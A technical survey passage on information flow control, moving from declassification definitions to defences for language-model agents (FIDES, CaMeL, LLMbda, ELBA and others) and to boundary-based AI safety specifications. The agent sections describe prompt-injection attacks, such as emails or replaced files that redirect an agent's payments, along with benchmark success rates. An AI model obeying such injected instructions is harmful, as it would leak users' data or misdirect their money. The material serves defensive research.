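They reject this program because the choice of branch may reveal whether h is 0, and nobody has marked that test as a release. A similar definition by Dam accepts it. Askarov and Sabelfeld, in *Localized Delimited Release*, restrict both what a program releases and where it does so.

### When the release happens

Some secrets are meant to be released eventually. A vendor may hand over a software key once the customer has paid, or a news agency may publish a report after an embargo ends. A rule for such cases has to name the event or deadline, and the program must not release the secret before then.

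The condition for release also needs protection. Suppose the news agency's program checks whether the embargo has ended, but takes the current time from the request. Anybody can then get the report early by entering a date after the embargo ends. The program must either use a trusted clock or check the claimed time before endorsing it. The condition must also not depend on other secrets, because the timing of the release could reveal information about them.

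Chong and Myers attach conditions for declassification to a variable's label. For example, a key might be secret until payment arrives and public afterwards. Their definition, noninterference "until", requires noninterference up to the last release. It covers only programs that a type system has accepted. Without that restriction, a program could satisfy the definition even if it checked a password, declassified the result and then published the password itself, because the definition doesn't restrict what happens after the last release.

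Other rules delay a release by making it require a lot of computation. Volpano and Smith designed a type system that lets programs compare a secret with a guess. Fredrikson's *Relaxing Noninterference* gives the typing rule, which assigns the answer the greatest label at or below those of both the secret and the guess, so comparing a secret PIN with a public guess gives a public answer. Volpano and Smith proved that no program accepted by their type system can reveal a whole secret in time polynomial in its length, except with negligible probability. As with the termination channel, this result is reassuring for a long random password but not for a four-digit PIN.

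### Four sanity checks

With so many definitions, it is easy to write one that has an unnoticed hole. Sabelfeld and Sands propose four principles for testing them:

- **Semantic consistency:** replacing code that contains no declassification with equivalent code does not change whether a program is secure.
- **Conservativity:** for programs without declassification, security means noninterference.
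- **Monotonicity of release:** adding a declassification to a secure program cannot make it insecure.
- **Non-occlusion:** a declassification cannot hide other leaks.

They checked the definitions above, among others:

| Definition | Principles it breaks |
|---|---|
| Delimited release | Non-occlusion |
| Relaxed noninterference | Semantic consistency |
| Robust declassification | None |
| Qualified robustness | Non-occlusion |
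| Mantel and Sands's intransitive noninterference | Monotonicity of release |
| Noninterference "until" | Semantic consistency, conservativity |
| Noninterference "until", extended to all programs | Monotonicity of release, non-occlusion |

Delimited release breaks non-occlusion because it collects escape hatches from the whole program, including code that never runs:

`if true then l := h * h else l := declassify(h * h, low)`

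The program always takes the first branch, which releases the square of h without declassifying it. The unused second branch makes this acceptable.

A subtler problem with qualified robustness is that it assumes endorsement can produce any value, so code that never runs may appear reachable. Sabelfeld and Sands illustrate this with a simplified definition that makes the same assumption about declassification. Their example program declassifies a variable that is always 0, and would declassify a second secret if the result were 42. It then publishes the second secret without declassifying it. Because the definition assumes that 42 is possible, it treats the second secret as possibly already released and fails to detect the leak.

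Mantel and Sands's definition breaks monotonicity because it assumes that an attacker can see when a declassification happens, even if it reveals nothing:

`if h = 42 then [l := l] else l := l`

Neither branch changes anything, and the program is secure without the brackets. With them, it does not satisfy the definition, because the attacker could tell from the declassification that h is 42.

Noninterference "until" breaks conservativity because it relies on a type system. The program `if h > h then l := 0` never assigns anything, but the type system rejects it because its condition uses the secret variable `h`. Any definition that requires programs to pass a type check will break semantic consistency for some pair of equivalent programs, because no type system can recognize all equivalences.

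Robust declassification passes all four tests, but it satisfies semantic consistency only if we count an assignment like `l := l`, which leaves the value unchanged, as different from doing nothing. This is because the definition assumes that an attacker can see every assignment to a low variable. The assumption is safe, but it makes the definition reject some harmless programs.

The first three principles are not enough. Sabelfeld and Sands invent a "naive release" policy that accepts a program if, for any two runs that start out alike for Low, either the runs stay alike or at least one of them declassifies something. This policy satisfies all three principles, even though it allows a single harmless declassification to be accompanied by any other leak. Sabelfeld and Sands don't require every definition to satisfy all four principles, but they advise designers to treat any failure as a possible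 vulnerability. When they applied the principles to their own earlier work, they found anomalies they had not noticed before.

### Whether the policy is right

Sabelfeld and Sands considered adding "why" as another question but decided against it, because the reasons for a release depend on the application and belong to the design stage. A release can therefore satisfy the definitions even if the designer's reasons for it are bad.

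Suppose a company with 100 employees publishes their average salary, 50,000. One employee leaves, and the next month the company publishes an average of 49,900 for the remaining 99. Total pay has fallen from 5,000,000 to 4,940,100, so anyone can work out that the person who left earned 59,900. Each month's program satisfies delimited release, because it publishes only the declared average. If no attacker influenced the program or its data, it also satisfies robust declassification. The policy was wrong to allow both averages, because together they reveal one employee's salary, though neither does so alone.

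These definitions also do not rule out policies that are too strict. They limit what a program may release but do not require it to release anything, so a cash machine that refuses every PIN satisfies all of them. Somebody has to decide how much a salary average may reveal or who may learn whether a PIN is right, just as somebody has to decide what a person's consent covers. A proof can show only that the program follows that decision.

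## Information flow control in language-model agents

In the systems described so far, an ordinary program moves the labelled data, and a checker can inspect the program's instructions. In a language-model agent, a model decides what happens next. It receives the user's request in the same stream of text as emails, files and web pages, so anyone who can add text to that stream can try to give the agent orders. For example, an email might end with a line telling the agent to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

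Developers can train a model to ignore such orders or run a classifier that looks for them, but neither guarantees protection. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers bypassed one combination of such defences every time and twelve others about as easily. Flow control is designed for a model that may obey anything it reads. It labels text by where it came from and limits what the agent can do after reading it.

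The hard part is labelling what the model writes. In `c := a + b`, a compiler can determine which variables affect the result. Nobody can reliably do this for a language model, because any word of the input may influence any word of the output. A sound system therefore has to give the output the join of the labels on everything the model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, calls better label propagation through models an open problem and warns of "label explosion", an extreme form of label creep.

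### From an email to a payment

Suppose a user tells an agent: "Pay Carla £40, and put the reference number from her email in the payment note." Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the loop that such agents run and add labels to it. For this task it works as follows:

1. The conversation starts with the user's request, which is public and trusted.
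2. The model asks to read the inbox. Reading changes nothing outside the agent, so the policy allows it.
3. The inbox tool returns Carla's email with a label of its own. The email is secret because only she and the user may read it, and untrusted because anybody can send an email.
4. The agent's program adds the email to the conversation, whose label rises to secret and untrusted.
5. The model asks to make the payment. Its request gets the label of the conversation. The program compares this label with the payment tool's policy, which demands a trusted request, and refuses.

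The program refuses the payment whether the email is honest or contains an order to pay a stranger. The payee and the amount came from the user, but they have passed through a model that has read the email, so they no longer count as trusted.

For secrecy, Costa and colleagues use finer labels that list who may read the data. When two pieces of data are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. The agent may send data out if every recipient is on the data's list. Carla wrote the email, so she is on the list and the payment note passes this check.

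### Separating the planner from the email

The agent can do better with two models. In the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, only the planning model can call tools and only the quarantined model reads untrusted text. The agent's program keeps tool results in variables, which the planning model refers to by name.

In the example, the program stores Carla's email as `email1`. The planning model asks the quarantined model to find the reference number in `email1`, and the program stores the answer as `ref1`. The planning model then requests a payment of £40 to Carla with the note `ref1`, and the program replaces `ref1` with the stored answer just before it calls the tool.

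| Part of the payment request | With one model | With two models |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | untrusted | trusted |
| Payee and amount | untrusted | trusted |
| Note | untrusted | untrusted |

The policy can now require trusted data for everything except the note. An instruction hidden in the email may still make the quarantined model return a false reference number, but it cannot change who gets the money.

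Two kinds of task remain difficult. If the user says "pay what Carla's invoice asks for", the amount comes from the email and stays untrusted. If the user says "pay Carla if she asks for the rent", the next step depends on the email, so the planning model must receive some information about it first. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single plan works for all the data the agent might find.

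CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has the planning model write a program for the whole task before the agent reads any data. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks labels and checks the policy at each tool call. The planning model cannot change its plan in response to a tool's result.

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, plans one step at a time. It hides a field from the planning model only if revealing it would raise the conversation's label, so the model might receive an email's date but not its body. The planning model can request a hidden value, but this raises the label and removes access to some tools. It can also query the quarantined model for an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. FIDES records the form in the label, and a policy may allow an untrusted yes or no because an attacker controls at most one bit, though in the rent example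 that bit determines whether the payment happens.

CaMeL has no soundness theorem. Besides the untaken-branch leak and the retry loop described earlier, Garby and colleagues found text operations in its interpreter that dropped the mark for untrusted data.

The FIDES theorem proves explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any fixed sequence of steps, changing the secrets does not change what the agent writes to public places. It does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of steps. For example, if the agent contacts a broker only when the user's balance is high, the broker learns something about the balance. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any tool call with public effects after any call that might have read a secret. Their theorem also treats the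 model as deterministic, although models normally sample their replies at random.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments while attackers plant malicious instructions in the data. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of the attacks they ran, 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks, 21 succeeded against FIDES with its checks off, and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks on.

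AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the team reviewed them by hand and rejected all three, which brought the count to zero. In reviews of this kind they found, for example, that the benchmark had counted attacks whose tool call the policy had blocked. They had also labelled a type of field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the result shows that the checks work when the labels match the attacks, but not whether a developer could have chosen those labels in advance.

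The checks also stopped legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding data in variables recovered part of the performance loss in every environment except travel, where the checks had not lowered the ordinary agent's performance and GPT-4o handled variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. The remaining failures in banking and Slack are harder to fix with a better model, because more than 40% of the tasks there are data-dependent, compared with 5% in the office environment and 10% in travel.

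### Conversations with labels

Garby and colleagues wanted a proof that covers whatever program a model might write. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value has a label and so does the conversation with the model. It has four operations for conversations:

- **Send** adds a message and raises the conversation's label to include the message's label.
- **Receive** samples the model's reply. If the reply contains code, the code runs with the conversation's label as its program-counter label.
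- **Fork** runs part of the program on a temporary copy of the conversation and then restores the original.
- **Clear** empties the conversation and resets its label to the current program-counter label.

A programmer can build the dual-model pattern from these operations. To quarantine Carla's email, the program forks the conversation, clears the copy, sends the email to the copy and receives an answer. The answer is labelled secret and untrusted, but the main conversation keeps its label because it never contained the email.

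A conversation is a form of memory, so like a variable, it can leak a secret when a program skips a branch. Suppose a program tells the model that x is false. If a secret bit is 1, it then tells the model that x is true. Either way, it then asks for x. When the bit is 0, the program skips the second message and the conversation keeps its public label, so the public reply reveals the bit. LLMbda prevents this with Austin and Flanagan's no-sensitive-upgrade rule, which halts the program when the bit is 1.

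Tools enforce their policies by testing labels. A payment tool, for example, can check whether the amount's label is at or below "trusted". The result of the check could leak information, so LLMbda labels it according to the level the amount's label was checked against, whatever the amount's label is. An older design gave the result the current program-counter label, which is sound only if there are just two labels.

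### Comparing random results

Garby and colleagues proved a property for LLMbda that they call termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. It compares the probabilities of results, as probabilistic noninterference does, but allows differences in whether runs finish, because a secret can make LLMbda halt a run.

For each starting point, let μ(q) be the probability that the program finishes with a result that looks like q to the observer. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability that the program never finishes. Two such distributions μ and ν are compatible if there is a third, ω, with

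`μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1`

We can check this by taking the larger of the two probabilities for each result and adding them up. The distributions are compatible if the total is at most 1.

For example, a program tosses a fair coin to choose A or B. If it chooses A and the secret is 1, it loops forever. Otherwise it outputs its choice.

| Result | Secret is 0 | Secret is 1 | Larger of the two |
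|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Never finishes | 0 | 1/2 | not counted |

The total is 1, so the distributions are compatible. A definition that ignores termination should give this result, because the secret affects only whether the program finishes. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing the probabilities among finished runs alone, but found that this did not work. In the example, B makes up half of the finished runs when the secret is 0 and all of them when it is 1, so the program would fail that definition.

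A program that always finishes and outputs either A or B fails the test if it outputs A with probability 3/4 for one secret and 1/4 for the other. The larger probability for each output is 3/4, and the two add up to 3/2.

The theorem covers every LLMbda program and every observer. If two starting points look the same to the observer, their distributions of results are compatible. For programs that always finish, compatible distributions are equal. For the rest, the difference between the distributions is limited by how often the program fails to finish:

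`½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2`

Here div is the probability of never finishing. In the coin example, both sides equal 1/4.

### Skipping what the observer cannot see

Proving the theorem requires finding a suitable ω for any two starting points that look alike. Smith and Alpízar did this for a simpler language by deleting all the high parts from the program's text. That is impossible here because the model may not have written some of the code yet.

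Garby and colleagues instead define a second way of running the same program. Whenever a label rises above what the observer may see, the skipping run abandons that part of the computation and puts an empty value in its place. They prove three facts about it:

- Each result is at least as likely in the skipping run as in the ordinary run. The parts it skips could only have produced values hidden from the observer, or kept the program from finishing.
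- Two starting points that look the same to the observer give the same skipping distribution, because the skipping run never uses anything in which they differ.
- The probabilities in the skipping run add up to at most 1.

The skipping distribution therefore serves as ω for both starting points. In the coin example, it skips the loop and gives A and B probability 1/2 each, whatever the secret is.

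### When the agent has to trust the email

Noninterference would stop an agent from ever acting on Carla's invoice, so LLMbda includes endorsement. In Garby and colleagues' example, an agent sorts an email into one of a few categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The email tool accepts only trusted subjects, so the program asks a quarantined model for the category, checks that the answer is on a fixed list and endorses it. If the list has eight categories, whoever wrote the email controls at most three bits of the subject.

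Endorsement deliberately gives up part of the integrity guarantee, but the insulated theorem shows that it preserves secrecy. For an observer who looks only at secrecy marks, the original theorem still holds even if an attacker writes all the untrusted inputs and the program endorses every one of them. Swapping the roles of the two marks gives the matching result that declassification preserves integrity.

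LLMbda's basic rule lets a program endorse data that is both secret and untrusted. Nonmalleable flow control would forbid this with only the four basic labels. If the labels listed readers, it could allow the endorsement for Carla's email, since she can read what she wrote.

### One proof for all models

Garby and colleagues wrote the LLMbda interpreter and checked their proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The interpreter treats the language model as an unknown function that takes a conversation and returns a reply. The theorems hold for any such function, so they cover a model that has learned to resist prompt injection as well as one that follows every instruction it reads. They also hold regardless of how the interpreter turns a reply into code.

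A further theorem shows that if the model draws each reply independently from a distribution that depends only on the conversation, the interpreter's results have exactly the distribution that the noninterference theorem is about. A hosted model that carried information from one user's conversation into another would break this assumption.

The proof also treats all data sources as part of the program, while a real agent exchanges data with outside services. Someone still has to label those sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

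### Results on the banking tasks

To test the language, Garby and colleagues used it to write an agent called Randori. Its planning model writes a program for the task and first tries it in an artificial world where all the data is trusted. The model can correct its mistakes there without an attacker influencing the corrections, and only the finished program runs on real data. This replaces the kind of retry loop that caused a leak in CaMeL.

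The experiments used AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each combined with nine attacks and repeated three times. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Model | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0 ± 18.9 | 65.0 ± 6.7 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0 ± 20.0 | 63.4 ± 6.8 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6 ± 22.0 | 59.5 ± 6.2 |
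| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5 ± 24.2 | 60.2 ± 7.2 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2 ± 23.3 | 56.2 ± 6.8 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7 ± 23.4 | 71.1 ± 7.7 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8 ± 21.4 | 72.2 ± 7.4 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5 ± 26.6 | 30.0 ± 8.1 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5 ± 26.6 | 41.5 ± 7.9 |

Garby and colleagues conclude that Randori is as useful as CaMeL without its checks, within the confidence intervals. But with 16 tasks, those intervals are so wide that a large difference could go undetected. Under attack with MiMo-v2.5, Randori's task completion rate was about 13 percentage points lower than unchecked CaMeL's, and the two intervals barely overlap.

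Randori's lead over CaMeL with checks is clearer, at least under attack. But the two agents enforced different rules, since Randori has only some of CaMeL's policies and its planning model may endorse data. Some CaMeL runs under attack also failed to complete.

Attacks on Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In 873 of these, the attack needed a tool or file that a program written for the user's task would never use, so writing the program in advance was generally enough to stop it. The other 423 runs are a better test of the labels, but they cover only 47 combinations of task and attack for each model, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%.

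Both successful attacks occurred with GPT-5.2 in the same scenario. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent would have blocked the payment, but it would also have blocked payment of an honest bill from the file, because both bills arrive by the same path and get the same label. CaMeL's developers saw the same kind of attack succeed in their own tests and placed it outside their threat model.

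Removing endorsement reduced Randori's completed runs from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Part of the agent's usefulness in such tasks therefore depends on what the planning model decides to trust. The model makes this decision before it sees any untrusted data, but the basic language does not stop it from endorsing too much.

### Attempts to reduce label creep

An agent can complete more tasks if its planning model is given the labels. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on FIDES and left its enforcement unchanged, so a bad plan cannot bypass the checks. The model receives the conversation's label and each tool's policy, and it must justify opening a hidden value before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse the value. If an email lists ten chores, a single endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

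With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many human interventions as FIDES and completed slightly fewer tasks. These figures are based on the assumption that the user approves every legitimate request, and the security claim holds only if the user stops every malicious one. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge, however, that people who see many approval requests start approving them without thinking. Carelessly endorsing data is worse than carelessly approving an action, because the endorsement affects every later step that relies on the data.

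Zhou and colleagues instead relax the rule that a quarantined model may not use tools. In their system, ELBA, agents write Haskell programs that must pass a type check before they run. A subagent can read untrusted text inside one of LIO's sealed sub-computations, which raises the subagent's label but not the main agent's. The subagent can still call any tool whose policy allows the raised label. The guarantee comes from existing proofs about LIO and a proof that properties of all well-typed programs carry over to the agent.

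On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on. The four models tested resisted all 105 of the benchmark's attacks even with policies off, so these attacks can no longer show whether a defence works. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by replacing a subagent's instructions with the attacker's text. Without policies, 16–42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none succeeded in 2,940 runs. The benchmark had scored 29 of those runs as successful attacks, but a manual review found that they were not. The policies also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

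*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make refusals recoverable. When the system blocks a call, it searches a list of registered ways to proceed. One is to do the risky reading in a disposable copy of the conversation, which may return only a value from a fixed set. The original conversation keeps its label. The paper notes that a compromised copy can still return a false value, so somebody has to decide separately whether to trust that value.

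An agent can also proceed by getting approval for one exact call. The approver may be a fixed rule, a person or a second language model, and the approval does not change any labels. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no call can go out below its required label without a logged approval within the approver's powers. They say this is not general noninterference. If the approver is a model, the proof does not cover whether it approved the right calls. In their tests, the system completed 64–91% of tasks, and they observed no successful attacks in 1,320 guarded runs.

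Costa and colleagues mention a similar shortcut, relabeling a document as trusted once a classifier has found no injection in it. They warn against weakening the guarantee too much this way, since the classifier may be wrong.

Other researchers try to give the model's output a lower label in the first place. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for a smaller set of messages from which the model can produce a comparable reply. The model writes its reply from those messages alone, and the reply gets only their labels. The discarded messages cannot directly affect the reply's wording, but they may have affected which messages the method kept. RTBAS, another agent system from 2025, uses either the model's internal attention or a second model to estimate which inputs mattered.

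*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels that record how much information an output carries about each source. Researchers might estimate this by removing or changing an input and measuring the effect on the agent's actions, or by studying the model's internals. The paper presents these as research directions and reports no results. Such measurements cover only the inputs tested, and an attacker can search for one with an unusually large effect. Unless someone can prove an upper bound on the influence, a system that relies on these measurements loses the guarantee that the join provides.

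Labels also have to last as long as the data. If an agent saves an untrusted email to its long-term memory and the label is lost, the agent may treat the contents as trusted in a later conversation. Kravchenko and colleagues point to MemLineage, a system that tracks where remembered items came from.

### Safeguards in current products

The safeguards these papers describe in commercial products are simpler than label tracking. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, report that GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor runs read-only tools automatically and asks the user before making other calls. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes permission rules, a model that assesses proposed actions and an optional sandbox. In December 2025, Google's security blog described a Chrome feature that restricts which websites an agent can read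 or change.

Controls like these depend on the action or the website, and an approval prompt appears whether or not untrusted text influenced the request. In Kolluri and colleagues' experiments, adding label checks to an ordinary agent that used o3-mini cut approvals across the benchmark from about 48 to 32, without reducing the number of tasks it completed. Microsoft has published a tutorial with code for FIDES, so developers can try such checks in their own agents.

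## Boundary-based safety specifications restated as flow policies

Label checks protect a user's data from an agent that may obey instructions in a stranger's email. Some writers on AI safety want boundaries to protect the user as well as the data. They would judge an AI system largely by whether it crosses the boundaries of people, and perhaps of animals and institutions.

Boundary-based safety rules are attractive because they might not have to specify what people want. Lakin (2023), in *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety*, gives the example of a bacterium, which survives only while its membrane is intact. Respecting the bacterium's boundary means leaving the membrane alone, which doesn't require working out the bacterium's preferences.

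### Critch's definition

The mathematics comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, splits the state of the whole world at each moment into four parts:

- **V**, the viscera, is the inside of a living system, such as a person's brain and organs.
- **A**, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the inside mostly controls, such as speech and movement.
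- **P**, the passive boundary, is the part that the outside mostly controls, such as what the eyes and ears register.
- **E**, the environment, is everything else.

Time passes in steps. If a lamp flashes in E, the flash reaches the eyes (P) one step later and the brain (V) a step after that. If the person then says "I saw it", the remark goes from V to A and then to E. Nothing passes directly between E and V. A and P together therefore form a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. Critch calls his version an approximate directed Markov blanket, approximate because real boundaries leak and directed because it has separate channels for outward and inward influence.

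Critch measures the leaks with two formulas:

```
Infil = Agg over t of I( V[t+1], A[t+1] ; E[t] | V[t], A[t], P[t] )
Exfil = Agg over t of I( P[t+1], E[t+1] ; V[t] | A[t], P[t], E[t] )
```

Here I(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the average number of bits of information Y gives about X to someone who already knows Z. Agg combines the values from all time steps into one number, for example by averaging them or taking the largest.

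Infiltration is high if someone who knows a person's entire state, including what the senses register, could better predict the person's next thoughts and actions by also observing the outside world. Exfiltration is high if someone who knows the outside world and the whole boundary could better predict what happens next outside by also reading the person's mind. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's blanket and treats exfiltration as a loss of privacy.

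Critch also requires a living system to make decisions that maintain its boundary. A decision rule gives the probabilities of the next V and A from the current V, A and P, ignoring E. If some rule describes the system perfectly, infiltration is zero.

### davidad's safety criteria

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, wanted a minimal standard for the first very powerful AI systems that would prevent catastrophe without capturing all of human ethics. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he conjectured that people could understand and write down a set of features of possible futures such that keeping all of them near zero makes an existential catastrophe unlikely. He was optimistic largely because of Critch and Scott Garrabrant's work on boundaries.

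*Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* collects several of his statements. In August 2022, he imagined an AI "night watchman" that only keeps its citizens secure. Each citizen's score falls when others violate their boundaries or when they have less than a basic share of natural resources. The AI's score is the lowest of these, so benefits to many people cannot make up for violating one person's boundary. In 2023, he proposed keeping a superintelligent system in a box and extracting only plans that provably meet safety criteria, which "include not violating the natural boundaries of humans".

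davidad later led Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme has since moved away from this idea. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that it dropped plans to build specialised AI systems and put more effort into mathematical tools. By April 2026, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), davidad had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann.

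*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis by Ammann, is about AI-assisted formal verification, starting with cybersecurity. It does not list respect for people's boundaries among its criteria, but it suggests one form of specification that sets an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to the system doing nothing. This resembles Goguen and Meseguer's definition, which compares a run with the same run after the forbidden party's actions are deleted. However, the thesis's comparison covers only outcomes that someone has declared harmful, and it tolerates a small difference.

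### The parallel with object capabilities

Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson see a precedent for boundaries in object-capability programming. A program in this style consists of objects that hide their contents from one another. An object can affect another only by sending it a request, which requires a reference to the receiver. The reference works as a permission, which the holder can pass on in its requests. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson compare a granted request to consent because the receiver's own code determines the response.

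They also recommend giving each object only the references it needs for its task. The capabilities in seL4 are references of this kind.

Capabilities alone, though, are a form of access control, since they determine which objects can reach which others. Bob's document viewer could still leak the payroll if it held references to both the payroll and Bob's folder. The parallel supports the idea of a boundary that opens on request, but a flow policy must still cover what happens to the information afterwards.

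### A policy with two mediators

Critch compares his definition with other theories of agents, but not with noninterference. The two can still be matched by reading the definitions side by side, because a blanket is in effect a list of permitted flows. In this table, rows are sources and columns are destinations one time step later:

| | Inside (V) | Active boundary (A) | Passive boundary (P) | Outside (E) |
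|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside (V) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Active boundary (A) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Passive boundary (P) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Outside (E) | no | no | yes | yes |

This policy is intransitive, like Rushby's policy for an encryption device. The inside may affect the active boundary, which may affect the outside, but the inside may not affect the outside directly.

An ordinary lattice of labels cannot express this. If a person's inside is labeled secret and trusted, and the outside world public and untrusted, the lattice forbids all flow between them, including speech, which would violate secrecy, and perception, which would violate integrity.

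The closest match to Critch's decision rule is the unwinding condition used in the seL4 proof. Both restrict what a party's next state may depend on, but the unwinding condition does not involve probabilities. Neither limits what comes in through a permitted channel.

The rest of the vocabulary translates roughly as follows:

| Boundary proposals | Information flow control | Where the match is loose |
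|---|---|---|
| Inside and outside | Two domains with no direct flow between them | Designers choose a computer's domains, but an AI system would have to locate people in the world |
| Active and passive boundary | Mediators | An encryption unit has one known job, while speech and the senses can carry almost anything |
| No exfiltration | Confidentiality of the inside | Mutual information depends on how likely each situation is |
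| No infiltration | Integrity of the inside | Mutual information depends on how likely each situation is |
| Consent | Endorsement of what enters, declassification of what leaves | A program marks its exceptions explicitly, and people often do not |

A patient endorses an outside influence by agreeing to an operation, and declassifies private information by describing a symptom to a doctor. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad argues that boundaries need such exceptions because an overzealous protector would otherwise stop a surgeon from cutting into a patient. He hoped that Critch could work out "boundary protocols", formal rules for when a crossing is acceptable, but did not see how to work out the mathematics himself.

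Critch sketches one answer using two paramecia, single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Neither violates the other's boundary, because each opens its membrane according to its own decision rule.

Research on endorsement suggests this test is too weak. A patient who agrees to an operation because the surgeon lied about it is still following their own decision rule. Robust endorsement would reject this consent because an untrusted party influenced the decision. But it would also reject honest consent, since an informed patient relies on the surgeon's explanation. The PIN check had the same problem, because a customer has to influence what the machine reveals. A boundary protocol would therefore have to specify which kinds of influence leave consent valid.

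### Likely situations and possible ones

The largest gap between the two sets of definitions is that noninterference covers every possible input, while mutual information depends on a probability distribution.

Suppose the outside world sends one of 2³⁰ signals, about a billion, straight into a person's brain. One of them is a trigger that sets a bit in the brain to 1, and all the others set it to 0. Nothing else about the person varies. Noninterference fails, because the trigger and any other signal have different effects. Infiltration depends on how often the trigger occurs:

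| Chance that the signal is the trigger | Infiltration per step |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2³⁰, with all signals equally likely | about 0.00000003 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| Certain | 0 bits |

The first row shows a hidden weakness that rarely appears by chance. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it at any time, so its rarity is no protection. In the last row, the attacker always controls the bit, but infiltration is zero because the signal never varies and so cannot improve anyone's prediction.

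One repair is to use the channel's capacity, which is the largest mutual information over every way of choosing the signal. Here the capacity is 1 bit. Capacity is zero exactly when no signal makes any difference, so in this example zero capacity and noninterference are equivalent. Real people always leak a little information, so a designer would have to decide how much capacity to accept, as the Orange Book did for covert channels.

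Even capacity does not measure how much harm a bit does. Averaging over time makes this worse, because one disastrous crossing hardly changes a lifetime average. Critch's formula also allows taking the largest value instead of the average, which avoids this dilution.

Mutual information can also miss a direct influence that duplicates a permitted one. Suppose a lamp stays either on or off all day, and a person's eyes register which. A wire also runs from the lamp into the person's brain. The signal from the eyes already reveals the lamp's state, so the lamp adds nothing to a prediction of the brain's state, and infiltration is zero. To find the wire, an experimenter would have to switch the lamp while holding the signal from the eyes fixed.

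Such an experiment tests for a causal effect, and Tschantz, Datta and colleagues proved in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2015) that noninterference amounts to the absence of one. A system violates probabilistic noninterference exactly when, for some fixed low inputs, changing the high inputs has a causal effect on the low outputs. Noninterference therefore matches the arrows in Critch's causal diagrams more closely than his own formulas do. A specification that follows the diagrams would require that, given the current V, A and P, the next V and A have the same probabilities for every possible state of the outside world. Critch's decision rule already has this form when it is exact.

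### Agents that move

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected that Markov blankets cannot follow things that move. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives his example of a grasshopper that may hop left or right, depending on what it senses. In a model of the world with one variable for each small region of space at each moment, a blanket is a fixed set of variables, chosen before anybody knows which way the grasshopper will hop. If the set surrounds both possible paths, it also encloses some empty air, and if it surrounds neither, it no longer contains the grasshopper after the hop.

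The modeller could instead use a variable for "the grasshopper, wherever it is". But Demski points out in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* that the model then already contains the grasshopper, so a Markov blanket isn't needed to find it. He credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat.

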